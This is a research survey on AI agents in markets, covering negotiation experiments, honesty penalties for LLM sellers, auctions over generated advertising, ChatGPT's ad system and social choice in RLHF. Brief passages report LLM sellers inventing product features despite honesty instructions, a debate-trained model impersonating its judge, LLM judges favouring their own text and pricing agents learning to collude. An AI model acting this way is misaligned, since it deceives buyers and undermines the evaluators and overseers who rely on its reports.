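In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026), a group based mainly at Yale, ran a controlled comparison of how five leading models haggle. The models bargained over single items 15,000 times, with every model playing buyer and seller against every model. Each side had a secret price limit, and neither knew whether any price would suit both. Agents made binding offers through a separate command, so the researchers never had to guess whether a price mentioned in conversation was an offer.

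As a seller, the most successful model opened far above its cost and then lowered its price in measured steps. It captured the largest share of the gains and closed the most deals. Among buyers, a model that conceded quickly captured the smallest share and closed the fewest deals.

A series of falling offers works because it lets the seller charge different buyers different prices. Suppose the seller's cost is 40 and the buyer's limit is equally likely to be 60 or 90. At a fixed price of 60, the seller always makes a sale and earns 20. At 90, the seller makes a sale half the time and earns 25 on average. A seller who asks 85 first and 60 later can earn 45 from a buyer whose limit is 90 and 20 from one whose limit is 60, or 32.5 on average. The plan fails if the buyer with the higher limit waits for the lower price, so patience helps too. Bergemann and colleagues found that patient agents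 did better.

Even strong models sometimes accepted prices that left them worse off than no deal, or failed to walk away when no price could suit both sides. In Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation*, an agent with $500 to spend on an iPhone for its owner negotiated the price down from about $1,000 to $900 and bought it. Bergemann and colleagues attribute such failures to a mismatch between bargaining and the models' earlier training, which rewards fluency and agreeableness.

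Further training can change this, but the result depends on the reward. When Bergemann and colleagues trained two small Qwen3 models on examples of good bargaining, the models roughly doubled their share of the gains but closed fewer deals. Reinforcement learning then restored the deals but lost some of the gains, using a reward that did not distinguish between sensibly walking away and accepting a bad price. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports better results with a larger model. Its trained 30-billion-parameter buyer scored 0.41 on a measure of how much surplus it captured from a GPT-5.4 seller, while the best untrained buyer, GPT-5.4 itself, scored 0.18. The trained buyer never went over budget.

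Upgrading a negotiating agent to a more capable model does not always get its owner a better deal. In the supply-chain negotiations in *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), GPT-5.2 struck fairer deals as a buyer than the much older GPT-4o-mini, leaving the seller $2,823 instead of $1,699. GPT-4o-mini closed deals less reliably but kept more for the buyer when it did.

### Project Deal

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), agents traded people's own belongings instead of invented goods. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 employees at Anthropic's San Francisco office about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how they wanted their agents to negotiate. Each person had a budget of $100. The agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals on the office chat system without asking the employees for approval.

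Anthropic ran four copies of the market in parallel. In two of them, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's leading model. In the other two, each person's agent had an even chance of running on the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. Only one of the four markets, an all-Opus one, was real, and participants learned which one only after a survey. Its agents made 186 deals, worth just over $4,000, from more than 500 listed items. People met to hand over the goods, which included a snowboard and a bag of 19 ping-pong balls.

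The table compares people whose agents ran on Opus with those whose agents ran on Haiku. The last column gives the probability of a difference at least this large if the choice of model had no effect.

| Outcome | With Opus | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Deals per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sells | 6.6 percentage points higher | 0.057 |
| Price received as a seller | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
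| Price paid as a buyer | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |
| Satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | 0.22 higher | 0.378 |

These gains are large relative to the median price of $12. An Opus agent sold a lab-grown ruby for $65 after several buyers bid up its opening price of $60. A Haiku agent opened at $40 for the same ruby, and a buyer negotiated it down to $35. But the price estimates cover only completed deals, so they could be too high if Opus agents were also better at finding promising partners. In an earlier study described by Stanford HAI, sellers with weaker agents lost up to 14% of their profit.

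Most of this advantage came at the other side's expense, because a price change that helps the buyer or seller hurts the other by the same amount. If both sides switched from Haiku to Opus, the two price effects would nearly cancel, and the price would rise by only $0.23. Suppose the stronger model cost each side $2 more per deal. Each would gain by paying for it whatever the other did, but if both paid, each would be about $2 poorer. This is close to a prisoner's dilemma, though the extra deals that stronger agents complete would make up for some of the cost.

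The people with weaker agents did not seem to notice. For the survey, participants saw the results of all four markets. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked their Opus results higher and 11 their Haiku results, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On a scale where 4 means fair to both sides, participants rated Opus deals at 4.05 and Haiku deals at 4.06. A survey this small could have missed a moderate preference. But customers in an ordinary market would have even less information, since they never see the deal another model would have made.

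Telling an agent to bargain hard made no clear difference to the price. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but they had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. After accounting for the higher asking prices, the gain was about $1 and could be due to chance. Aggressive buyers paid no less. The agents could follow instructions about style, and one negotiated throughout as a down-on-his-luck cowboy at its owner's request.

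Carefully written prompts may matter more than a remark in an interview. In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025) held a contest in which entrants wrote and refined prompts for negotiating agents, which then took part in more than 180,000 negotiations. Walsh, writing for MIT Sloan, reports that warm agents tended to do better, while aggressive ones sometimes won good terms but more often ended without a deal. This is compatible with the Yale result, in which the best seller opened high and then conceded, since a seller that keeps its price high gets no deal from a buyer who cannot pay it.

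The volunteers in Project Deal were colleagues with a free $100 and no reason to cheat one another, so the market was friendlier than most. Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a more controlled sequel, had agents trade books on behalf of employees in six offices. After a five-minute chat with its owner, an agent's ranking of ten books agreed with the owner's on 61% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. The choice of model again mattered more than the instructions, but the market fell short mainly because agents knew too little about their owners.

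### When exact values stop trades

An agent needs to know its owner's wishes, but it is less clear whether it should also know the other side's. Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should Know What?*, tested this with ten models, having separate copies of the same model trade with each other. They told each agent to maximise its own gain and varied only what it learned about the others.

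One of their markets was a double auction, in which three buyers each submitted a bid and three sellers each submitted an asking price, all at once and with no chance to revise. The auction paired the highest bid with the lowest asking price, the second-highest with the second-lowest, and so on. Each pair traded at the midpoint of its two prices, until the auction reached a pair whose bid was below the asking price and stopped. Under coarse disclosure, agents learned only the order of the buyers' values and of the sellers' costs, while under full disclosure they learned every exact figure. The table shows what share of the maximum total gain the agents achieved.

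| Model | Coarse disclosure | Full disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 99% | 91% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 94% | 92% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97% | 78% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 95% | 64% |
| Grok 4.7 | 97% | 62% |

The cause was that, with full disclosure, sellers run by every model set their asking prices further above their costs, and buyers run by every model but one bid further below their values. The auction still matched the right buyers and sellers, and for Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 the pairs it formed could have produced more than 99% of the possible gains. But in many of these pairs the seller asked for more than the buyer bid. For example, a seller with a cost of 30 who knows that the buyer's value is 90 may ask for 80, while the buyer, who knows the seller's cost, may bid 40. They then lose a gain of 60. The losses were concentrated in markets like this one, where even the least profitable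 worthwhile trade left a wide gap between the buyer's value and the seller's cost.

Such a pair cannot easily use game theory to settle on a price, because bidding and asking the same price is an equilibrium at any price from 30 to 90. Each side can therefore hope for the price that suits it best. Failing to trade is also an equilibrium if the seller asks 90 or more and the buyer bids 30 or less, because neither can then gain by changing only its own price. Language models had already failed at coordination games of this kind in simpler tests.

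When agents could talk, full disclosure of exact values made deals more common but sometimes less even. Erdogan and colleagues scored each deal by Nash's product, scaled so that an equal split of the gain scores 1. If the seller's cost is 40 and the buyer's value is 70, a price of 55 scores 1 and a price of 67 scores 0.36. In six-message negotiations, full disclosure raised Grok 4.7's agreement rate from 80% to 100%, but the average score of its deals fell from 0.89 to 0.17 because whoever made the first offer took most of the gain. But seven of the ten models did better overall with full disclosure at this length.

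Exact values helped most when a good trade was hard to find. In swaps of two kinds of goods, full disclosure lowered GPT-6 Sol's gains from 98% to 91% of the maximum but raised Claude Sonnet 5's from 72% to 86%. With ten kinds of goods, nine of the ten models gained more with full disclosure.

Giving the exact figures to a mediator is one way to get the benefit without the harm. When Erdogan and colleagues had a mediator propose the swap with the highest total gain that both agents would accept, full information produced nearly the best possible results. Myerson's bargaining plan relies on the same arrangement.

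### Penalties based on unreliable complaints

A mediator that compares reported values cannot tell whether a seller's claim about a product is true, such as whether a jacket is waterproof. In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), four language models competed with one another as sellers by writing product listings. They made up most of the features they added, even when told to be honest, and buyers that were also language models usually preferred the false listings.

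A marketplace rarely knows the truth about each product, but it does see complaints. The simplest rule would lower a seller's rating in proportion to them. This punishes honest sellers, because some satisfied buyers complain by mistake. It is also too lenient toward highly rated sellers, whose claims buyers check less carefully, so each lie produces fewer complaints. Yang and colleagues dealt with both faults in one formula:

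penalty = c(1 + λr) × max(0, D − τ)

D is the seller's complaint rate, r is its reputation from 0 to 1, and c sets the overall severity of the penalty. The platform ignores complaints up to a tolerance, τ, which it sets slightly above honest sellers' complaint rate. In the simulation, about 5% of buyers complained about honest sellers and τ was 7.5%, so honest sellers incurred no penalty. A seller with a complaint rate of 17.5% exceeded the tolerance by 0.1. With λ at 3.6, its penalty was 0.1c if it had no reputation and 0.46c if its reputation was perfect.

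Honest sellers kept all their sales under this rule, compared with 91% under a strong flat penalty and 96% under three established reputation systems. With all four models, the new rule also gave the best combined result for buyers and honest sellers.

The penalty alone protected buyers by sending fewer of them to low-rated sellers, but it hardly changed what the models wrote. The models made far fewer false claims only when the program added a note after each fall in their rating, prompting them to reconsider what they had recently changed. With a version of the note that stayed in memory, the share of invented features fell by about 0.6 for the two models that made the most false claims and by 0.17 and 0.34 for the others. A platform can penalize any seller but may not be able to add a note to a seller's private prompt. The seller's owner has a reason to add one, because a lower rating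 reduces sales.

A seller that understood the rule perfectly could invent just enough to stay within the tolerance. By the researchers' calculations, this would mislead about 2% of buyers, or 12.5% if mistaken complaints were four times as common. The protection fails when misled buyers complain barely more often than satisfied ones. Yang and colleagues did not study sellers that work together. This is a serious gap because pricing agents can learn to do so.

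### Equal budgets and market boundaries

Other proposals start from the whole market instead of a single sale. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) classifies agent markets by whether someone designed them and by how permeable they are, meaning how easily events inside them affect the ordinary economy and vice versa. The researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, expect that without intervention a vast, unplanned and highly permeable market will arise.

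Automated trading is thought to have caused the "flash crash" of 2010, a sudden collapse in share prices. Agents that negotiate thousands of times faster than people could cause similar collapses in other markets. One safeguard would be to give agents a separate currency and control its exchange for ordinary money, so that a collapse in their market would do less damage outside it. A completely sealed market would be useless, because agents must eventually buy things that people want. No single company can decide how isolated the market is, because each company that connects it to the outside economy makes the whole market less isolated.

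To divide shared resources such as computing time, Tomašev and colleagues adapt an auction proposed by the philosopher Ronald Dworkin. Every user's agent gets the same amount of the currency and bids according to how much its user wants each resource. The result should pass Dworkin's envy test, meaning that nobody prefers another person's purchases and leftover currency to their own. Suppose each agent starts with 100 credits. Ann's agent spends 60 on a night of computing, and Ben's spends 30 on access to a dataset. Ann then has the computing time and 40 credits, while Ben has the dataset access and 70 credits. The result passes the test if neither would rather have what the other has.

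Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that equal budgets do not make the agents equally good at spending them. In Project Deal, everyone began with $100, but people with Haiku agents still paid more and received less. A skilled agent would have less of an advantage in a single sealed auction where honest bidding is best than in open haggling. The proposal also does not help people who have no agent, and a fair division may produce a lower total gain than an unequal one.

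### Threats between delegates

Bargaining does the most harm when it fails and someone carries out a threat. Suppose two firms each send an agent to settle a dispute over a shared warehouse. Each agent can demand the better half or yield. If both demand it, the firms go to court and lose 5 each.

| | Other demands | Other yields |
|---|---|---|
| Demand | −5, −5 | 3, 1 |
| Yield | 1, 3 | 2, 2 |

This is a game of chicken with several equilibria, and the firms may have no idea which one their agents will play. In *Safe Pareto improvements for delegated game playing*, Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer (2022) looked for Pareto improvements, which are changes that make at least one party better off and none worse off. Such a change is safe, in their sense, if the principals can rely on it without predicting what their agents will choose.

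In the example, the firms could agree to replace court with a quick arbitration that costs each of them 1, but tell their agents to bargain as if a clash still cost 5. The agents would then make the same choices as before. Any settlement they reached would be the same, but if they clashed, each firm would lose 1 instead of 5.

The instruction to act as if a clash cost 5 is essential. If a clash really did cost 5, then in the equilibrium where both agents choose at random, each would demand one time in seven, 2% of disputes would end in a clash, and each firm would expect 1.86. If a clash cost only 1 and the agents knew it, each would demand one time in three. Clashes would rise to 11% of disputes and each firm would expect only 1.67, so the lower cost would leave both firms worse off. If a clash costs 1 but the agents follow the instruction, clashes stay at 2% and each firm expects 1.94.

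The researcher Tobias Baumann had earlier proposed the surrogate goal, which applies the same reasoning to one-sided threats. A company that expects extortionists to threaten its customer records could make its agent care just as much about a worthless file, and make that file slightly easier to attack. An extortionist would then do at least as well by threatening the file, and the company would lose nothing of value if the agent refused to pay. The agent must not give in more often than before, or the surrogate goal would cost the company money.

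Each firm in the warehouse dispute would be tempted to cheat by secretly telling its agent the true cost of arbitration. The agent could then demand every time against an opponent that demands one time in seven, raising the firm's expected payoff from 1.94 to 2.43. The firms therefore need a way to inspect each other's agents. They also need agents that play the same way when the story changes but the numbers don't, which language models often fail to do. Before relying on the method, both firms would have to check that their agents demand equally often in the court and arbitration versions.

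## Auctions over generated text, from 2023

In the sales described so far, the goods exist before anyone bids. When a person asks a chatbot about holidays in Hawaii, an airline and a hotel may both want to pay for influence over a text that nobody has written yet. An ordinary auction would let the highest bidder write the whole advertisement. A language model could instead write one advertisement for both firms, if there were a way to decide how much influence each should have and how much each should pay.

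In *Mechanism Design for Large Language Models*, Dütting, Mirrokni and colleagues (2023) designed an auction for text generated jointly for several advertisers. In standard mechanisms, bidders report how much they value each possible outcome. But a vocabulary of 50,000 words and word fragments allows about 10⁹⁴ texts that are 20 items long, and no advertiser can put a price on each one. An advertiser can instead supply a language model that writes the kind of text it wants, and the auction uses that model in place of a list of values.

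### The token auction

A language model writes one token (a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark) at a time. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability and draws one at random. In the token auction, each bidder provides a model and a single number, its bid. The mechanism mixes the models' probabilities, draws a token from the mixture and adds it to the text. All the models then continue from the same text.

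The simplest way to mix the bidders' token distributions is to average them, weighted by the bids. Suppose only two tokens are possible, A and B. The first bidder's model gives them probabilities of (0.8, 0.2) and the second's gives (0.2, 0.8). If the first bidder bids 3 and the second bids 1, the mixture gives A a probability of (3 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.2)/4 = 0.65 and B a probability of 0.35.

A model's probabilities show what a bidder would like most, but not how much it dislikes the alternatives. Dütting and colleagues therefore assumed only a partial order over mixtures, a ranking that leaves some pairs undecided. A bidder prefers one mixture to another if, for every token, the first mixture's probability is at least as close to the bidder's own and errs in the same direction. For example, a bidder whose model gives (0.6, 0.4) prefers (0.7, 0.3) to (0.8, 0.2). It may or may not prefer (0.5,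 0.5) to (0.8, 0.2), because (0.5, 0.5) gives the first token too little weight and (0.8, 0.2) gives it too much.

They then asked for two properties:

- **Payment monotonicity:** when a bidder compares two possible bids, the one that brings a better mixture also costs more.
- **Consistent aggregation:** if one bid brings a better mixture than another against some set of rival bids, it never brings a worse one against any other set.

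Any mechanism with both properties is equivalent to one with monotone aggregation, in which raising a bid never gives the bidder a worse mixture. This is because payments are numbers and can always be ordered. If payments follow the bidder's preferences, the bidder must be able to rank all the mixtures its own bids could produce. Consistency makes this ranking the same whatever the others bid. The designer can therefore renumber the bids to match the ranking without changing any result, and needs to consider only monotone rules.

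Linear mixing is monotone. If the first bidder raises its bid from 3 to 7, the probability of A rises from 0.65 to 0.725, closer to the 0.8 that the bidder wants. Log-linear mixing, which averages the logarithms of the probabilities and resembles the way developers train models on rewards, is not monotone. Suppose one bidder's model assigns three tokens the probabilities (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) and another's assigns them (0.5, 0.1, 0.4). With equal bids, log-linear mixing gives the first token a probability of 5/9, although both bidders want 1/2.

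### What each bidder pays

A monotone rule makes it possible to charge a bidder the lowest bid that would have brought the same token, as in a second-price auction. In the example with A and B, the mechanism can draw a random number r between 0 and 1 and output A if r is below A's probability in the mixture. The first bidder's payment then depends on r:

- If r is below 0.2, the token is A. It would have been A even if the first bidder had bid 0, so the bidder pays nothing.
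- If r is between 0.2 and 0.65, the token is A because of the bid. The bidder pays the lowest bid that would still have produced A, which is (r − 0.2)/(0.8 − r). When r is 0.5, for example, it pays 1.
- If r is above 0.65, the token is B and the bidder pays nothing.

On average, the first bidder pays about 0.38 for this token. Suppose the bidder values getting A instead of B at v. For each r, the mechanism in effect offers the change from B to A at a price the bidder cannot affect, so bidding v is optimal. This reasoning is less reliable for a whole advertisement, because the same bid applies to tokens of different importance to the bidder. An airline, for example, cares far more about its brand name than about a choice between "a" and "the".

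### Alpha Airlines and Beta Resort

Dütting and colleagues demonstrated the auction with a version of Google's Bard model modified to let them read the token probabilities. They gave the same model two prompts, one asking for a one-sentence advertisement for a flight with Alpha Airlines and the other for a stay at the Beta Resort. As Alpha's share of the total bid fell from 100% to zero, the text went from naming only the airline to naming both firms and then only the resort. With linear mixing, both names appeared when Alpha's share was between 75% and 40%. With log-linear mixing, both appeared only at 50% and 45%.

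The joint advertisements read smoothly partly because each prompt told the model that it was an expert at combining two ads. Several texts included offers that neither prompt had mentioned, such as a free fourth night. When the bidders were two competing hotels, Beta Resort and Gamma Hotel, the text usually named only one of them. When their bids were nearly equal, linear mixing produced the wrong names, "Gamma Resort" and "Beta Hotel".

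The researchers set the bids themselves, so the demonstration did not test whether advertisers would bid sensibly or whether the payments would be acceptable. It also did not measure whether readers found the advertisements useful.

### Hybrid names and exaggerated models

The invented hotels illustrate a problem with auctions that choose one token at a time. Suppose the two hotels bid equally, and each model always picks its own word for both halves of the name. A quarter of the texts will name the Gamma Hotel and a quarter the Beta Resort. The other half will name a business that does not exist, which neither bidder wants. This happens because each model picks a token as if it will also write the rest of the text, but a rival's model may write the next word.

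Dütting and colleagues expected further training to prevent such mistakes. They also defended the approach by arguing that language models do not plan whole texts, so next-token probabilities are the natural thing to auction. That argument fits the models of 2023 better than current ones, which often reason about an answer before writing it.

The theory also assumes that bidders submit their true models and behave strategically only in their bids. In a later summary of the work, Duetting and Zuo (2025, *Mechanism design for large language models*) call this realistic because a model encodes preferences in a way that is not obvious. But a bidder can exaggerate its preferences without understanding the encoding. In the example with A and B, suppose the first bidder submits a model that always chooses A. With bids of 3 and 1, the mixture becomes (0.8, 0.2), which is what the bidder wanted. If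 it instead lowers its bid to about 1.29, it gets the same (0.65, 0.35) mixture as before, but its average payment falls from 0.38 to 0.21. An advertiser that defines its model only through a prompt could try this by adding an instruction to mention the brand at every opportunity.

Readers do not bid in the token auction, so it can produce text that pleases the advertisers but is useless to the person who asked the question. *Mechanism Design for Quality-Preserving LLM Advertising* (2026) addresses this by including the value of ordinary, unpaid content in total welfare. It runs a separate auction for each segment of the answer, such as a sentence, and sets a minimum price that excludes any advertisement that would lower total welfare. How well this protects readers depends on how accurately the platform estimates what the unpaid content is worth to them.

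### Bidding on complete answers

Another way to avoid hybrid names is to generate several complete answers and then let bidders compare them. According to Dütting and colleagues, a 2024 design by Soumalias and colleagues draws the answers from a reference model and gives bidders an incentive to report their preferences truthfully.

The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism, which charges each participant for the loss it causes the others, is a simple example of how an auction over generated text can work. Suppose a model has written four answers. Each firm reports how much it values each answer, and the platform adds its own score for how well the answer serves the reader.

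| Answer | Airline | Resort | Reader | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names only the airline | 6 | 0 | 3 | 9 |
| Names only the resort | 0 | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| Names both | 4 | 4 | 2 | 10 |
| Names neither | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The mechanism picks the answer that names both. Without the airline, it would have named only the resort, for a total of 8. The resort and the reader now get 6 between them, so the airline pays the difference, 8 − 6 = 2. By the same calculation, the resort pays 9 − 6 = 3. If the airline exaggerated its value for the first answer to get itself named alone, it would pay 8 − 3 = 5 for an answer worth 6 to it, and its gain would fall from 2 to 1. If the reader's score for the plain answer were above 10, no advertisement would appear.

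Reporting preferences honestly is a dominant strategy for bidders in this mechanism, even though they report their full preferences rather than a single number. However, the mechanism can only choose among the answers it has, so it may miss a better joint text. Generating more answers helps but takes more computation. According to *LLM-Auction* (2025), designs that account for the text often need extra model calls for every additional advertiser or candidate answer, which makes them hard to run for many users at once.

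Selling places in a summary requires less from bidders. In a 2024 design by Dubey and colleagues, advertisers bid to have their content placed in a summary written by a language model. Each advertiser reports only what a click is worth to it, as in search advertising. By Myerson's theory, such an auction can be truthful if raising a bid never reduces the bidder's expected clicks. The platform must therefore predict how many clicks each version of the summary would bring, and the model must give each advertiser the prominence it paid for.

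Later designs account for the effect one advertisement can have on clicks on another. This makes the best combination of advertisements harder to compute, so some designers accept weaker guarantees. *A Truthful-in-Expectation 2-Approximation for Pair-Specific Cascade Auctions in AI-Generated Content* (2026) presents a mechanism in which honest bidding is optimal only on average over the mechanism's random choices, and the result is at least half as good as the best possible one.

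### When a model also decides the payments

In 2024, Nicolas Della Penna described a mechanism run by a capable language model. People or agents submit free-form reports in ordinary language, and the model reads them, chooses the outcome and sets the payments. The method is called self-resolution because no outside event needs to confirm who was right. It works under the strong conditions that the model is accurate and that the reports overlap enough for each participant's knowledge to be inferred from the others' reports.

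*Beyond Self-Resolution* (Della Penna, July 2026) explains what can go wrong when a single model both awards a job and judges the result. Suppose a company wants to move an important computer system and asks several agents for plans. One model reads the plans, picks a provider, and later decides whether the work succeeded and how much the provider is paid. The provider's plan should affect who gets the job, but if it also affects the verdict on the work, the provider may earn more by writing persuasively than by doing the job well. Training has already produced similar behaviour in Google DeepMind's debate experiments, where a model learned to impersonate its judge. Language-model judges also tend to favour text they recognise as their own.

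Della Penna's remedy is to separate the decision from the evaluation:

1. Convert each report into an official record of its claims, forecasts and evidence.
2. Make the decision using everyone's records.
3. Judge each provider on evidence that its own report did not influence, such as hidden tests or a later audit.
4. Write the public explanation from the decision and the evidence.

Complete separation is hard to guarantee, so the paper calculates how much leakage a mechanism can tolerate. Let ε be the most by which a provider's own report can change the probability of any verdict on its work. Let L be the range of possible payments, γ the amount by which honest advice out-earns the best dishonest report when there is no leakage, and D the most the provider could gain by steering the decision itself. Honesty remains optimal if

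γ > D + 2Lε

Half of the 2Lε comes from changing the verdict on one's own work, and half from telling a biased evaluator what it favours. Suppose payments range from $0 to $100, γ is $15, D is $3 and ε is 0.07. Then D + 2Lε is $17, which exceeds γ, so the guarantee fails. Multiplying all payments by ten restores it, because γ becomes $150 and D + 2Lε only $143. If ε is 0.08, 2Lε exceeds γ however much the payments are scaled up, so raising pay cannot restore the guarantee. The principal could instead base a randomly chosen quarter of the payments on evidence the provider could not have influenced. This would cut ε from 0.08 to 0.06, and the guarantee would hold with the tenfold payments.

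Self-resolution has another problem when there are many advisers. If their payments depend only on the shared record and they all know much the same thing, one adviser's false report barely changes the record or that adviser's payment. The reward for honesty then shrinks exponentially as the overlap in their knowledge grows. Comparing each report with a record built from everyone else's reports keeps the reward constant, much as peer prediction does.

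These results cover only how payments are settled. Della Penna notes that separation does not prevent advisers from colluding or entering under several identities. A principal must also find out what ε is, and when many verdicts are possible, testing a system from outside cannot show that ε is small. Della Penna recommends limiting the report's influence by design, using techniques from privacy research that cap how much any one input can change a result.

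### How ChatGPT sells advertising

Advertising in chatbots has become a large business without using these ideas. OpenAI announced in *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) that ChatGPT's advertising revenue had reached an annual rate of $1 billion by the end of August, less than 200 days after the ads launched. Each ad is labeled and appears below the answer. Its headline, description and images come from one advertiser, and OpenAI states that advertising does not influence the answers.

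EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) describes how ChatGPT's ad system chooses an ad. The system searches for ads that match the conversation, and a language model proposes candidates. Separate checks cover relevance, policy and budgets, and then an auction program sets the placement and price. Another model writes a neutral introduction to the ad. The ad system runs separately from the model that writes the answer, so a slow or failed ad does not delay the reply.

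According to OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT*, advertisers can pay for views or clicks, and OpenAI recommends that those bidding manually start with a maximum of $3 to $5 per click. OpenAI called the sale a "relevance-weighted, second-price auction" in an earlier version of the page, but the current version omits the phrase. In the usual form of such an auction, the platform multiplies each bid by a relevance score. If one advertiser bids $4 with a relevance of 0.5 and another bids $3 with a relevance of 0.8, their scores are 2 and 2.4. The second advertiser wins and pays $2.50, the lowest bid that would have matched the first advertiser's score.

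Advertisers increasingly leave the bidding to OpenAI. In August 2026, the company made automated bidding the default for eligible new ad groups, according to Rijo (2026), *ChatGPT Ads makes automated bidding the default in new ad groups*. In November, it began replacing two manual bid limits with targets for average cost, according to Southern (2026), *ChatGPT Ads Is Replacing Max Bid & Max CPC With Cost Targets*. Automated bidding of this kind resembles the search advertising that Parkes called a working version of the revelation principle.

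However, the proof that bidding honestly is the best strategy in a second-price auction applies to a bidder who states the most it would pay for one item. An average target doesn't state that maximum. With a target of $3 per click, an advertiser could buy one click for $1 and another for $5, even if no click is worth more than $4 to it. OpenAI also runs the auction and places the automated bids, so advertisers have to trust it in both roles, with little to check it against. *6 Months Into ChatGPT Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) found prices from $3 to $22 per click and no published benchmarks to explain the difference.

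There is no public evidence that any company uses the token auction, auctions over complete answers or Della Penna's mechanisms to sell advertising. Duetting and Zuo wrote that their examples were not an announcement of any change to Google Ads. ChatGPT's design protects the reader more simply, by keeping advertisers out of the answer. A business that depends on trust has good reason to do this. In Axios' *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform* (2026), an OpenAI executive told reporters that ads "do not influence the core organic model".

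Privacy is another obstacle to the token auction, because each bidder's model must read the text so far to suggest the next token. OpenAI does not share conversations with advertisers, and it decides which ads to show entirely within its own system, even when advertisers bid through outside software, as The Information reported in *OpenAI Sign Deals With Magnite, PubMatic to Fill Unused ChatGPT Ad Space*. A platform could avoid sharing the text with advertisers by running their models itself, as Dütting and colleagues did with their two prompts.

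Advertisers may still gain more control over generated text. In September 2026 OpenAI began testing Sponsored Agents, which it introduced in *Reimagining advertising with AI*. A person who clicks on an ad can start a conversation with an agent that the advertiser sponsors. Each agent has one sponsor, so OpenAI does not need an auction to combine several firms' preferences. The agent works for the seller, which again puts the reader's interests at risk.

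## Learning from people who disagree or misreport, from 2023

Unlike an advertiser, who pays to shape one text, the people who rate a model's answers during training shape all its later answers. Developers long treated raters' choices as noisy measurements of a single set of preferences. Since 2023, many researchers have treated raters more like voters, who disagree and may gain by misreporting their preferences. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* argues that social choice, the study of collective decisions, is well suited to this problem.

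### From comparisons to scores

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a developer shows raters two answers to the same prompt and asks which is better. The developer uses these choices to train a reward model, which scores answers. Reinforcement learning then makes the language model more likely to write high-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), models trained this way wrote better summaries of Reddit posts than the human-written ones used for comparison.

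The step from choices to scores relies on the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians have used since 1952. It has the same form as the formula for a language model's choice between two options at a temperature of 1. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, a rater prefers A with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Training adjusts the scores to make the observed choices as likely as possible. If answers A, B and C have scores of 2, 1 and 0, raters should prefer A to B 73% of the time, B to C 73% of the time, and A to C 88% of the time. The third figure follows from the first two because the score gap between A and C is the sum of the other two gaps, but raters' actual choices may not fit this pattern.

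### When scores misrepresent the choices

Suppose three equal-sized groups rank three answers differently. The first ranks them A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Two-thirds of people then prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A, which is called a Condorcet cycle. No set of scores can match all three majorities, because A would have to score higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A. The Bradley-Terry model gives all three answers the same score and wrongly predicts an even split on every pair. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) proved in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that a reward model can represent the majorities' preferences if and only if there is no such cycle.

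Scores can also mislead when there is no cycle. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) gives an example in which A is the best answer, B is second and C is worst. Raters prefer A to B 60% of the time, A to C 60% of the time, and B to C 88% of the time, perhaps because C's flaw is obvious next to B but hard to notice next to A. Most raters choose the better answer in every pair, but the Bradley-Terry model gives B the highest score. When raters compare each pair equally often, the model ranks answers by their average win rate, which is 64% for B and 60% for A. Collecting more comparisons of the same kind does not correct the ranking.

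Voting theorists call this ranking the Borda rule. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* shows that the Bradley-Terry model and broad generalizations of it fail basic standards for combining people's preferences.

It is less clear how much this matters in practice. Liu and colleagues proved that if raters' rankings are partly random, the chance of a cycle approaches certainty as the number of possible answers grows. But that cycle could be among three poor answers, where it would do no harm. Xing found a cyclic pattern, larger than chance would explain, in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from different models. *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) analyzed selected models from the same site and found that GPT-4 beat all the others, although the data did not fit a consistent ranking of them all. These results suggest that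 the Bradley-Terry assumption is not exactly true, but they do not show that cycles often prevent a clear winner.

Language models that act as judges also produce cycles. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) reports cycles in 4.7% of tests for GPT-4o and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5 when the models judge long answers to questions. Each model judged alone, so disagreement between people cannot be the cause.

### Nash learning from human feedback

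Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, replaced the scores with a game. They trained a preference model that reads two answers and estimates the probability that a randomly chosen person would prefer the first. It can represent a cycle because it never has to put all the answers on one scale. They then looked for the policy

π* = arg max over π of min over π′ of P(π ≻ π′)

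Here π and π′ are policies, which assign a probability to each possible answer, and P(π ≻ π′) is the chance that a person prefers an answer from π to one from π′. In a game between the two policies, each one's payoff is its win rate against the other. No policy can beat the Nash equilibrium policy more than half the time.

In the cycle above, a policy that always answers A loses two-thirds of its comparisons to one that always answers C. The equilibrium is to give each answer one-third of the time. Against this mixture, A wins half its comparisons with A, two-thirds with B and one-third with C, for an average of one-half. B and C also average one-half.

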